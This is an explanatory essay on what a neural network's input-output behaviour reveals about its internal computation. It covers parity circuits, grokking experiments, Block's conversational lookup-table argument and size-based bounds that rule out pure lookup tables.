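# Lookup Tables, Circuits and Agency: What a Neural Network's Inputs and Outputs Reveal About Its Internal Computation

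## Types, behaviour, lookup tables and circuits

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs. The constants in that arithmetic are called weights. An automatic procedure called training adjusts them little by little until the outputs fit a large set of examples. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. What can we learn from this description about the computation between input and output?

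We can describe a system at three levels. Its input-output type is the kind of input it takes and the kind of output it produces, such as text and next-token probabilities. Its behaviour is the mapping from particular inputs to particular outputs. This can mean the mapping on the inputs somebody has tested or on all possible inputs, and the difference matters a good deal. Its internal computation is the series of steps it takes to get from input to output. Arguments tend to confuse these levels when they conclude that a language model is only an enormous lookup table, that it cannot be an agent because it only predicts text, or that it must have something like an agent inside because it predicts so well.

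Engineers know the type of a language model completely, because they chose it. Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, also counts the architecture, the training rule and the training objective among the things people fully understand, since somebody had to write the code for them. People do not fully understand what training has put into the weights. Gyges accepts that a language model is literally "glorified autocomplete" but adds that this is about as informative as knowing that a river is water. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of networks' internal mechanisms), use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what anyone understands about how they do it.

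### The parity of n bits

The parity function shows that each level does not determine the next. The parity of a string of n bits is 1 if the number of ones in the string is odd and 0 if that number is even.

The input-output type is n bits in, one bit out. For n = 3 there are eight inputs, and a function may assign 0 or 1 to each independently, so 2⁸ = 256 different functions share this type. They include parity, majority (are most of the bits ones?) and the function that always gives 0. Likewise, a language model with random weights, whose output is gibberish, has exactly the same type as one that writes working software. The dispute over whether a network is "just" a function approximator depends largely on how much people read into the type.

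Once someone has fixed the behaviour on all inputs, there are still many ways to produce it. A lookup table is a store with a separate entry for each input, from which the output is read. For three bits it has eight rows:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

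A circuit is a set of simple operations, or gates, wired together without loops. The useful gate for parity is exclusive-or (XOR), which takes two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Two such gates do the whole job:

- a = x₁ XOR x₂
- parity = a XOR x₃

On the input 101, the first line gives a = 1 and the second gives 1 XOR 1 = 0. This is correct because 101 has two ones, and the circuit computes it without containing a row for 101.

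At three bits, the choice between the table and the circuit hardly matters. But each additional bit doubles the number of rows in the table and adds only one gate to the circuit. For n = 100, the table needs 2¹⁰⁰ rows, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and the circuit needs 99 gates. We call a circuit compressed if it is far smaller than a table of the behaviour it produces. The term refers only to size. A compressed circuit may apply one general rule, or it may combine thousands of special cases and still be much smaller than the full table.

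The 99 gates can be arranged in more than one way. In a chain, each gate updates a running parity with the next bit, so the last gate can't run until the other 98 have finished. In a tree, the gates take the XOR of pairs of bits, then of pairs of those results, and so on, which finishes after seven rounds. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations that must happen one after another, so the chain has depth 99 and the tree has depth 7, although both compute the same function with the same number of gates.

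Parity also shows how far tested behaviour can mislead. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 short bit strings and asked for only their parity. The model was right on all thirty strings of up to four bits but wrongly classed 11000 as odd. OpenAI has since superseded GPT-5.2, and this particular error has no lasting importance. But a tester who had stopped at four bits would have seen no errors and falsely believed that the model computed parity.

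### How a neural network is a circuit

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Two such neurons are enough to build an XOR gate. Given bits a and b, one neuron computes ReLU(a + b), the other computes ReLU(a + b − 1), and the next stage subtracts twice the second result from the first. The output is 0 if both bits are 0, 1 if exactly one bit is 1, and 2 − 2 = 0 if both are 1.

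Neurons sit in layers, and each layer uses the results of earlier ones. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, adds attention, which lets the computation at one position in the text use values computed at earlier positions. Nothing flows back to an earlier layer, so a forward pass, one run of the network from input to output, is a circuit with arithmetic in place of logic gates. Its depth grows with the number of layers. The blog post *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025) describes circuits as "fixed hardware" and treats the learned weights as determining which circuit one has. Complexity theorists often model a network as a circuit of constant depth whose gates test whether a weighted sum passes a threshold. This model is rough, since developers add layers from one generation to the next, and its limits are largely unknown. The same post notes that nobody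 has proved that even NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check, contains a problem that such circuits of manageable size can't solve.

A lookup table can itself take the form of a network, and this is why "table or circuit?" is a poor question to ask of one. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, give three designs for the parity of three bits, each with one layer of ReLU neurons:

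- Eight neurons, one for each row of the table. Each responds to its own combination of bits and to no other. For n bits this design needs 2ⁿ neurons.
- Six neurons. Two of them respond to broad groups of inputs and push the output towards "odd"; the other four each recognise one of the four even inputs and override that push.
- Four neurons that work only from the sum of the bits. If −1 stands for a one, +1 for a zero, and X for the sum, the output is 1 + 2·ReLU(X − 1) − ReLU(X + 1) − ReLU(−X − 1). This comes to −1 when the number of ones is odd and +1 when it is even.

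All three designs give an output of the same sign on each of the eight possible inputs. No test of behaviour can therefore tell them apart, so we have to look at the weights.

Larger systems do make mistakes, and their behaviour gives some clues about how they compute. Sato also tested multiplication in Qwen2.5, a family of language models of several sizes. A model with 1.5 billion weights gave 42 for 1 × 21. One with 32 billion gave 1006 for 34 × 29. The right answer is 986, so the last digit is correct and the error is exactly 20, much like a mistake in carrying. Across the family, the correlation between a model's accuracy and frequency statistics from a large text corpus fell from 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the largest. Sato interprets this as a shift from memorised products to rules of arithmetic. That is reasonable, but it is inferred from behaviour alone, and a good collection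 of partial rules might produce similar errors.

### The loop around the network

A single forward pass gives probabilities for only the next token. To produce a paragraph, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The program adds a loop that the network itself lacks, so the number of operations that can happen in sequence is no longer limited by the depth of one pass.

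A model that must give the parity of 100 bits at once has to combine them all within one forward pass. If it may write the running parity after each bit, each pass only has to perform one XOR. Text like this, which a model writes before its answer and can then use as input, is called a chain of thought. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives upper bounds on the expected error of a transformer that learns parity. The bound grows exponentially with the length of the string when the model must answer in one pass, but only linearly when it writes out intermediate steps. An actual one-pass model could do better than its upper bound.

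A reader's comment under the forum post *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* points out that attention gives each pass access to internal values from earlier positions, in addition to the written tokens. If an early layer has computed something at one position, later layers can use it at every position that follows, even if the text doesn't record it. Each such step uses up layers, and a model has only something like a hundred, so the number of steps is limited. Still, far more information can pass this way than through a single token.

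### What training fixes and what it leaves open

Before training, the designers choose the network's input-output type and its number of layers, which sets the depth of a forward pass. Training then adjusts the weights to produce good outputs on the training examples. If training succeeds, it largely determines the network's behaviour on those examples, but it does not directly determine the behaviour on other inputs or determine the internal computation.

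Merrill and colleagues showed the gap in behaviour with a version of parity in which the input had 40 bits but only three affected the answer, and the network had to learn which three. They trained networks of 1,000 neurons on 1,000 of the roughly one trillion possible strings. Accuracy on the training examples reached 100% early, while accuracy on fresh strings was still at the level of guessing. Much later in training, accuracy on fresh strings also jumped to 100%, a pattern researchers call grokking. Nobody could have distinguished the states before and after this jump from the training examples alone. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes the earlier state as a dense solution that exploits incidental patterns in the random bits of the particular sample.

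After the jump, Merrill and colleagues could discard almost the whole network without changing its predictions. Six neurons were enough in three of their five runs, and eight in the other two. They speculate that training had produced something like the six- and eight-neuron designs above, but the number of neurons is weak evidence of how a network computes its answers. None of the runs got as small as the four-neuron design, the smallest of the three.

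The starting weights can matter as much as the data. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small transformers with two attention layers to sort lists of 16 numbers. The models saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. All reached perfect accuracy. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some models still sorted perfectly while others fell to about zero accuracy, so the two groups had been sorting by different means. On lists longer than any in training, the models that needed the second layer still sorted almost without error, and the others failed. Even at short lengths, the models that failed could not sort runs of consecutive integers, which random lists of 16 almost never contain.

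A network may also contain more than one method for the same job. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) hypothesises that networks often have several separate mechanisms where one reusable mechanism would do. One reason to expect this, given in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), is that few of the representations that solve a given problem are tidily organised.

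### Two senses of "circuit"

In complexity theory, a circuit is the whole arrangement of gates from input to output, and in that sense an entire forward pass is one circuit. Interpretability researchers use the word for part of a network. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a circuit as a subgraph of a network, made up of features (the properties to which neurons or combinations of neurons respond) and the weights that connect them. In an image classifier, they traced how curve detectors draw on simpler line detectors, and found parts that compute AND, OR or XOR over visual features. To distinguish the two uses, this report calls a part of a trained network that carries out one identifiable job a component circuit. In the parity experiment, the full network of 1,000 neurons is the circuit, and the six or eight neurons that compute the parity are a component circuit.

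The boundaries of a component circuit depend partly on the investigator's choices. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses "circuit" to mean a small subset of parts that preserves a substantial share of the network's performance on some task, under a stated intervention and measure. A different subset may qualify under a different intervention or measure, whereas the gates of a whole forward pass don't depend on either choice.

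### Four positions

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), a short draft, is a recent statement of the view that networks are tables. It claims that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. It predicts, for instance, that a model will be far better at chess than at chess with altered rules. Taken literally, this is a claim about behaviour, and it depends mostly on what counts as "similar". The draft also allows that models can split a rare task into common ones and solve those, which a strict lookup table, with one entry for each input, cannot do.

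The opposing view is that networks are algorithms, or at least contain them. The essay *Against LLM reductionism* accepts that the comparison with tables and autocomplete is partly right, but cites evidence that language models can learn general algorithms and use representations of the world. An intermediate view is that a network is a very large collection of small rules or shallow computations, only a few of which are used for any given input. This view and the algorithmic one are equally consistent with a compressed circuit, so we can't choose between them based on size alone.

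The remaining position is that none of this matters as long as the behaviour is the same. Gyges remarks that people drive cars without understanding engines, but he also thinks that not knowing the mechanism makes it much harder to verify that a model will do what its makers want. The sorting models support his concern, because they behaved the same only on the lists that the researchers tried first. This objection doesn't apply to two systems that agree on every possible input. The philosopher Ned Block had that case in mind when he imagined a machine that converses sensibly by looking up stored replies.

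## The lookup table that could hold a conversation

The idea of a lookup table that could hold a conversation began as an objection to Alan Turing's test for machine thinking. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a computer and a human and tries to tell which is the computer. The interrogator may ask anything, and the computer may use any trick to mislead, such as pausing over an arithmetic problem and then giving a plausible wrong answer. Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with the question of how often interrogators would decide wrongly.

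In the preface to their 1956 collection *Automata Studies*, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, noted that one could in principle design a machine with a stored response to every possible input. The input would include everything that had happened so far, and the machine would only look up its replies in a kind of dictionary. With a suitable dictionary it would pass Turing's test, but looking up replies is not what we ordinarily mean by thinking. Shannon and McCarthy therefore held that a definition of thinking must say something about how a machine arrives at its responses.

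The philosopher Jack Copeland, in a 2004 introduction to Turing's paper, objects that Turing never offered a definition of thinking. Turing allowed that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would fail the imitation game, so he can't have believed that success was necessary for thinking. Success might still be sufficient, but the lookup table is a possible counterexample.

Philosophers now discuss the objection in the form that Block gave it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He began by making the behavioural view of intelligence as strong as he could. Turing's test relies on human judges, who are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removed the judge and supposed, for the sake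 of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without presupposing intelligence. He also made the criterion a capacity to reply sensibly rather than a tendency, because a paralysed person, or a clever one who plays dumb, still has the capacity.

The resulting definition is that intelligence is the capacity to produce sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, whatever they may be. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. The words "whatever they may be" extend the definition to all possible inputs, including those no interrogator tries.

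### How the machine works

Block's machine meets this definition by storing conversations.

1. Consider every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour or less. English has a finite number of typable letter strings, so the number of these strings of sentences is finite too.
2. A large team of programmers selects all the strings that read as conversations in which every second sentence, the machine's side, is a sensible contribution. To make the replies convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say if her nephew sat her down at a teletype.
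3. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence, B.
4. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and prints its fourth sentence. It continues in this way until the hour is over.

The machine looks up the whole conversation so far, so it can refer to something the interrogator mentioned forty minutes earlier. It never gets stuck within the hour, because every remark, even gibberish, has some sensible reply, and the programmers have stored it.

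Block also describes a tree version, which stores a single reply to each possible remark at each stage. If the interrogator could type only "yes" or "no" and had three turns, the tree would hold 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 replies. This version is a lookup table in the strict sense, and each row starts with the conversation so far instead of the three bits used in the parity table. Its input-output type is close to that of a language model in its loop.

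The same design could control a robot as well as a typed conversation. Block argues that an intelligent being could have senses with limited resolution, like a Martian whose eyes send its brain a series of black-and-white dot pictures. Only finitely many sequences of such pictures fit into a given time, so programmers could in principle list them all and store a movement for each. The resulting robot would act as sensibly as a person, using only lookups.

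### The argument

Block's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The machine has the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.
2. The machine has no intelligence of its own. Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster".
3. Therefore, the capacity to give sensible replies is not sufficient for intelligence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to deny one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that many people regard the case as a decisive objection to any purely behavioural condition proposed as logically sufficient for having a mind, though the entry's own wording is more cautious.

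Block also concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. The claim is modest because it rules out at least one kind of processing but does not require all intelligent beings to process information in the same way. If we met Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, Block would still call them intelligent even if we found that their psychology was quite different from ours. He also admits a small gap in his argument. He has shown that the machine could converse sensibly, but not that it could match the responses of a particular real person. He thinks the programmers could close this gap by using a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say.

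### The time limit

A table built for one-hour conversations has no entry for the sixty-first minute, whereas a person who has talked sensibly for an hour can usually keep going. So an examiner might choose the length of the test at random to keep the programmers from preparing for it. Block replies that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years.

The objection is stronger than this reply implies. For any length you choose, some table passes a test of that length, but no finite table passes tests of every length. A general procedure for conversation might pass them all if it had unlimited time and memory. Similarly, a procedure that updates a running parity works for strings of any length, while a parity table works only up to the length it was built for. Because Block fixes the time limit in advance, his test measures the capacity to converse for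 an hour rather than the capacity to converse in general.

Block accepts that people probably have an unlimited capacity under a suitable idealisation. But he argues that stating the idealisation requires describing language mechanisms with unlimited memory, a desire to reply sensibly, and protection from interference by the emotions. A strict behaviourist can't make these claims, because they are about what goes on inside. Block also imagines programmers who keep adding to the tape for as long as the conversation lasts but never see the interrogator's remarks. If their tape could grow forever, even endless sensible conversation would not logically require the machine producing it to be intelligent.

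### Who filled the table

If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the tape. Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies that somebody else composed. But the person at the other end of the radio has to hear the question first, while the programmers finished their work before the conversation began. The machine can therefore reply sensibly without anyone's help during the conversation, which the radio can't do, even though neither has any intelligence of its own.

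Block thinks that not every machine's intelligence can be credited to its programmers. If engineers built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, it would come up with replies that none of them had thought of. The machine's intelligence would then be its own, just as a child's intelligence is the child's own even though the child owes it to their parents.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, takes the question of origin much further, although his subject is consciousness rather than intelligence. He asks how a giant lookup table (GLUT) that matches the inputs and outputs of a human brain could come to exist, given that almost all tables of that size would produce nonsense. He argues that if somebody computed the entries from a complete description of a brain, the table's remarks about consciousness come from that computation, much as a philosophical speech on a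 mobile phone comes from the person at the other end. If somebody instead generated every possible table and picked out the right one, the remarks come from whatever did the picking, since it had to distinguish human-like talk from nonsense. If a philosopher stipulates that the right table turned up by luck, Yudkowsky traces the remarks to the philosopher, a conscious person who chose that table for the example.

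This explains where the sensible replies came from, but it doesn't mean that the table itself has a mind. Yudkowsky says that a table that arose by pure chance would not be conscious. Block makes a similar point about intelligence. He says that a string-searching machine produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent as one made by people, because its processing would be just as elementary. Yudkowsky's reply is therefore compatible with Block's argument.

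In practice, lookup tables that give sensible replies by luck don't turn up, so sensible conversation is strong evidence of a mind somewhere in its history, although that mind may not be inside the thing that is talking. Scott Garrabrant later made a related conjecture about agent-like behaviour and its causal history. Yudkowsky also considers a chatbot that remixes what people have written about consciousness, and traces its talk back to the conscious people who wrote the original text. That reasoning applies readily to language models, but it leaves open what a model itself does with the text. Block's programmers wrote every reply in advance, but a language model's training text can't contain the reply to every question that users will later ask.

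### Denying that the machine is unintelligent

A behaviourist can also reject Block's verdict on the machine. Block has no definition of intelligence that implies this verdict. He says the machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, which may have something to do with general principles of learning and problem solving, and he regrets that he can't say more. He doesn't think he needs a definition, because we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips are alive without having a better one.

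He also appeals to how we already use the word "intelligent". In his example, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and relays each grandmaster's moves to the other. We might think Jones was a genius until we learned how he did it. The example shows that a good performance can mislead us, but Jones is an imperfect analogy for the table. His behavioural capacities are worse than they look, as a game against a single grandmaster would reveal, whereas no conversation within the hour would expose the table.

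Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour instead of its internal processes. If he is right, the case gives no support to psychologism. Some behavioural differences are easy to find. For example, a table completed last year can't discuss this morning's news. Block replies that a castaway who has heard no news for twenty-five years may still be intelligent, and that the programmers could choose to simulate one.

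One reader of Yudkowsky's post commented that he had no problem with a giant lookup table being conscious. Block himself warns that intuitions about odd imaginary minds are easy to manipulate. A person-shaped robot operated by an army of little people may seem obviously mindless, but so might the molecules in a real brain to an observer small enough to stand among them. He trusts his intuition about the lookup table more because he can trace it to the extreme simplicity of the machine's processing.

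According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024), most philosophers agree that Block's machine is not intelligent. Their agreement does not prove it, but whether they are right hardly matters for the relation between behaviour and internal computation. Even a behaviourist who calls the machine intelligent must accept that it gets its replies by searching a list.

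### Block's answer about size

Nobody could build the machine, because it would have to store too many strings. Block quotes a rough estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ for an hour's conversation, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. His main answer to this objection is that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a definition of what intelligence is, and a coherent counterexample refutes such a definition even if the laws of nature rule it out.

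He then suggests that the laws of nature may allow the machine. If matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit into a space the size of a human head. If the machine does break a law, the law is one of physics rather than human psychology, so the definition can't be a psychological law either.

Block's more practical suggestions reduce the storage. The tree version avoids much duplication, and the test could use Basic English, which has 850 words. The machine could also be as imperfect as a person, who misreads sentences, gets bored and complains about the test. A fairly small set of trees, together with some of ELIZA's tricks, might then be enough. Block concedes that such tricks only postpone the explosion in size, because the purpose of the machine is "to substitute memory for intelligence". They also mean that the machine is no longer a pure lookup table, because it applies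 one rule to many different inputs.

Copeland replies that Turing needed to claim only that, in the actual world, whatever plays the imitation game well thinks. A machine that could exist only under different physical laws is not a counterexample to that claim. Turing took practical limits seriously. The mathematician Max Newman once remarked that a machine could find the best move in chess by analysing every variation, if one didn't mind waiting thousands of millions of years. Turing answered that time was the real technical difficulty.

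Block and Copeland can both be right. Block refutes the claim that sensible conversation is all there is to intelligence. Copeland defends a different claim, that sensible conversation is a reliable sign of thought in our world. This claim needs support from facts about storage and speed.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to include such facts in the definition of intelligence. He defined it as the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each additional step of a task multiplies the resources required. Block objects that this is a condition on internal processing, so anyone who adopts it has accepted psychologism. He also finds the condition ambiguous. If a system must avoid the explosion altogether, humans may fail, since our own methods may only postpone it. If postponing it for long enough is sufficient, some version of Block's machine may pass.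 These are serious problems for a behaviourist, but someone who only wants to know whether a particular system is a lookup table can accept Block's first point.

### Language models as "Blockheads"

Philosophers now commonly call Block's machine "Blockhead". Millière and Buckner treat the claim that language models are Blockheads as a null hypothesis, one to hold until evidence refutes it. Similarly, psychologists who study animals try to explain clever behaviour by reflexes or simple conditioning before they credit the animal with reasoning.

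The hypothesis is worth taking seriously. A large model's training text contains an enormous number of dialogues and academic papers, which include the answers to many questions a tester might ask. Neural networks can also memorise randomly assigned labels for millions of examples, where there is no rule to learn. Researchers worry about test questions that appear in training data because a model that has already seen them could simply recall the answers.

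Millière and Buckner conclude that language models are more than Blockheads, because they can blend patterns from their training text into new output. One experiment they cite is by Wang and colleagues, who gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, an existing text-based game as an example and asked it to write a new one in Python based on a task description. GPT-4's program ran in 28% of cases, and in 57% when it could read the error messages and correct its code. Millière and Buckner call this "very tentative" evidence that the model represents how objects in the game interact. The same reasoning would apply to a newer model with a higher score.

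Results like this refute the idea that a model only retrieves memorised text, since a store of training texts has nothing to return when somebody asks for a game that nobody has written. But Block's machine would pass the programming test perfectly, because it has an entry for every possible request, including those nobody has made before. Block designed it to pass every behavioural test within its time limit, so no such test could count against it. To rule out Block's table, researchers need evidence about storage or about the network's internal computation. Millière and Buckner likewise hold that behavioural evidence is not enough, and that researchers must examine and intervene on the models' internal workings.

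They also criticise the opposite error, which they call the Redescription Fallacy. A critic commits it by arguing that a language model can't have some mental capacity because it merely does linear algebra or predicts the next token. One might as well argue that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers that strike strings. The critic would have to show that no system of that description could have the capacity. Calling a model a lookup table is different because it is a claim about the model's internal computation. If the claim were true, anyone who shares Block's verdict would have good reason to deny that the model is intelligent. But the fact that the model was trained to predict text doesn't establish that it is a lookup table.

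More recent writers have used lookup tables to argue about consciousness in language models. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has argued that no falsifiable and non-trivial theory of consciousness could count models like GPT-4 as conscious. *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* (Julian, 2026), a blog post written as a rebuttal, claims that not even a civilisation with the resources of a galaxy could build a true lookup table, and that any version one could build would be conscious. This bold claim is about consciousness rather than intelligence, the property Block discussed. It also relies on the physical limits that Block considered irrelevant.

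A language model has a finite vocabulary of tokens and a maximum input length, so it has a finite number of possible inputs. A table with exactly the same behaviour therefore exists in the mathematical sense. Any parity circuit also has an equivalent table, but that doesn't make the circuit a table. Many mechanisms, including lookup, could logically produce a sensible conversation of limited length, so Block's case gives us no reason to think that any real network is a table. To find out how a network produces its replies, we have to consider physical facts that Block could reasonably ignore, including how much the network can store.

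## How size rules out a pure lookup table

Behavioural tests can rule out a lookup table if we also know the system's size, but not on their own. A table must store every answer it gives, while a program that calculates them can stay the same length however many questions it answers.

### A book of sums

Levesque (2009) worked this out for arithmetic in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* He was responding to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a book of instructions to write replies that pass for a native speaker's. Searle concluded that the right behaviour doesn't show understanding. Levesque thought this conclusion depended on what the book was like, so he replaced Chinese with a task whose book he could describe.

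In Levesque's version, a person who can't add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return their sum. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person turns to the chapter given by the first number, then to the section given by the second, and so on until they reach an entry containing the sum. Hardly anyone would call this adding, but Book A would need (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ entries.

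Book B is the length of a pamphlet and contains a 10 × 10 table of the sums of single digits, with instructions for adding up a column, writing down the last digit and carrying the rest. It gives the right answer for all 10²⁰⁰ lists, and Levesque holds that a person who memorises it has learned to add.

Levesque considers a shorter Book A with only 10²⁰ entries, which he took to be the most that engineers could store at the time. The probability that it contains a randomly chosen list is 10⁻¹⁸⁰. Testing a few random lists would therefore show that the book is missing answers, even though those lists are a tiny fraction of all possible lists.

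The same 10²⁰ entries would cover every sum of *two* ten-digit numbers. A table that size is physically possible, so correct answers on this easier task don't rule one out.

Levesque goes further and argues that any feasible method for the twenty numbers must be addition. If you can't look up the whole answer, you have to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results. This is plausible for a task with exact answers but harder to apply to Chinese, and Levesque admits we can only "wave our hands" about what that book would contain. He argues that conversation is more complex than summing a list and so should be harder to fake. That is a good reason to reject a table of conversations, but we can't infer much from it about what the book would have to contain instead.

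### Conversations that do not fit in the universe

Copeland's defence of Turing, that sensible conversation is a reliable sign of thought in the actual world, needed facts about storage. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a table could keep up a conversation if only the laws of physics limited its builders:

1. People speak at about 200 words a minute. Shieber assumes that English carries one bit of information per character, or five bits per word, which comes to about 16.7 bits per second. There are then about 2^(16.7t) different conversations lasting t seconds.
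2. He allows the builders to store one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres on a side, throughout a sphere the size of the universe. This gives them about 2⁶¹⁰ bits.
3. Since 610 / 16.7 ≈ 36.6, the table runs out of room after 36.6 seconds.

In a universe ten times as old, the sphere would have a thousand times the volume, but the limit would rise only to 37.2 seconds. A signal would also need billions of years to cross a store that large. If replies must arrive during the conversation, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. With a more realistic storage density of one terabit per cubic centimetre and a sphere one mile in radius, the limit is 5.6 seconds.

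These figures understate the size of the table needed. Shieber's rate of information describes ordinary English, so they leave out replies to gibberish, which an interrogator is free to type. At the same rate, an hour's talk carries 60,000 bits, which allows for about 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ conversations, so Block's quoted estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ was far too low. Shieber concludes that the memorising machine is no objection to treating the Turing test as a sufficient condition for intelligence. His calculation doesn't affect Block's claim, which was only about logical possibility.

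Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, instead uses the table to argue that a computer could pass the test in principle. The physicist Roger Penrose had tried to show the opposite with arguments about the limits of computation. Aaronson supposes that two people would never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one was convinced that the other was conscious. A table listing every possible history of that length, with the next reply beside each, would not fit into the observed universe, but it would be finite, so a computer could in principle use it to reply.

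Anyone who still thinks that no machine can pass the Turing test has to argue about resources. They could claim that every program that passes needs time, memory or length that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, which would make a lookup table about the best possible program. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this claim and thinks mathematicians have little hope of proving it at present, even if it is true. If it were true, ruling out a table because of its size would also rule out any other machine that could pass. This worry doesn't arise for an existing system, because we can measure its size and observe what it does.

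### Harwood's bound

Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, turned the argument into a formula. He counts a program as a lookup table if it stores a representation of each input-output pair and searches these representations for the answer. The representations may be compressed, so the question is how small the table can get. For example, if the same long string appears in many cells, a short codeword can stand for it.

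1. Suppose the program has answered N inputs correctly. A table needs a cell for each input and each output, so it has T = 2N cells. Let nᵢ be the number of cells that contain string i. These numbers add up to T.
2. If the codeword for string i has lᵢ bits, the whole table takes up L = Σ nᵢlᵢ bits.
3. The program must be able to tell where one codeword ends and the next begins. The Kraft–McMillan inequality, a standard result in coding theory, states that this is possible only if Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1. You can think of this as a budget of 1, of which a one-bit codeword uses up a half and a two-bit codeword a quarter.
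4. The shortest table uses the whole budget. Minimising L under this condition, with a Lagrange multiplier λ, gives nᵢ = λ ln 2 · 2^(−lᵢ) for every string. Each string's share of the budget is therefore proportional to how often it appears, so 2^(−lᵢ) = nᵢ/T and lᵢ = log₂(T/nᵢ).
5. The minimum size is L = Σ nᵢ log₂(T/nᵢ). If all the cells are different, every nᵢ is 1 and L = T log₂ T.

In Harwood's example, a program seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. If none of the test inputs already ends in a thousand zeros, no input matches any output, and all the cells are different. Suppose the program is one million bits (125 kilobytes) long. For T = 62,750, log₂ T is about 15.94, so T log₂ T is just over one million. Once the program has answered about 31,400 different inputs correctly, it can't be a pure lookup table. A real table would run out of space sooner, because the formula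 leaves out the code that searches the table and turns codewords back into strings.

The count is higher for functions with few outputs. Parity has only two outputs, and if half the test strings are odd, the formula gives N(log₂ N + 3) bits. A million-bit program would then have to answer about 53,500 strings. Harwood recommends testing inputs that should lead to many different outputs.

The result rules out only a lookup table. As Harwood points out, the program might compute some other function that agrees with the expected one on every input tested.

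### Tables that store less

A table doesn't always have to store its inputs. The three-bit parity table could omit its input columns, because the rows are in order and each row's position identifies its input. Book A works the same way. If a table stores only its N outputs, all different, the same calculation gives N log₂ N bits, and the million-bit program has to answer 62,750 inputs instead of 31,400. For parity, each row needs only one bit, so the number of inputs rises to a million.

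A table addressed by position still needs a place for every possible input, which for strings of 100 bits means 2¹⁰⁰ places. Hashing avoids this by using a fixed calculation, called a hash function, to turn a long input into a short number that serves as the address. One reader of the post raised this possibility and suggested counting the different outputs instead of the inputs. Harwood agreed that this is the number that matters for excluding lookup at any point in the program. He had assumed that a table would return an error, or at least a wrong answer, for an input it doesn't contain, but a hashed table returns whatever it finds at the address. For parity, this would be right about half the time, so testing new strings would soon reveal that the program was using a table.

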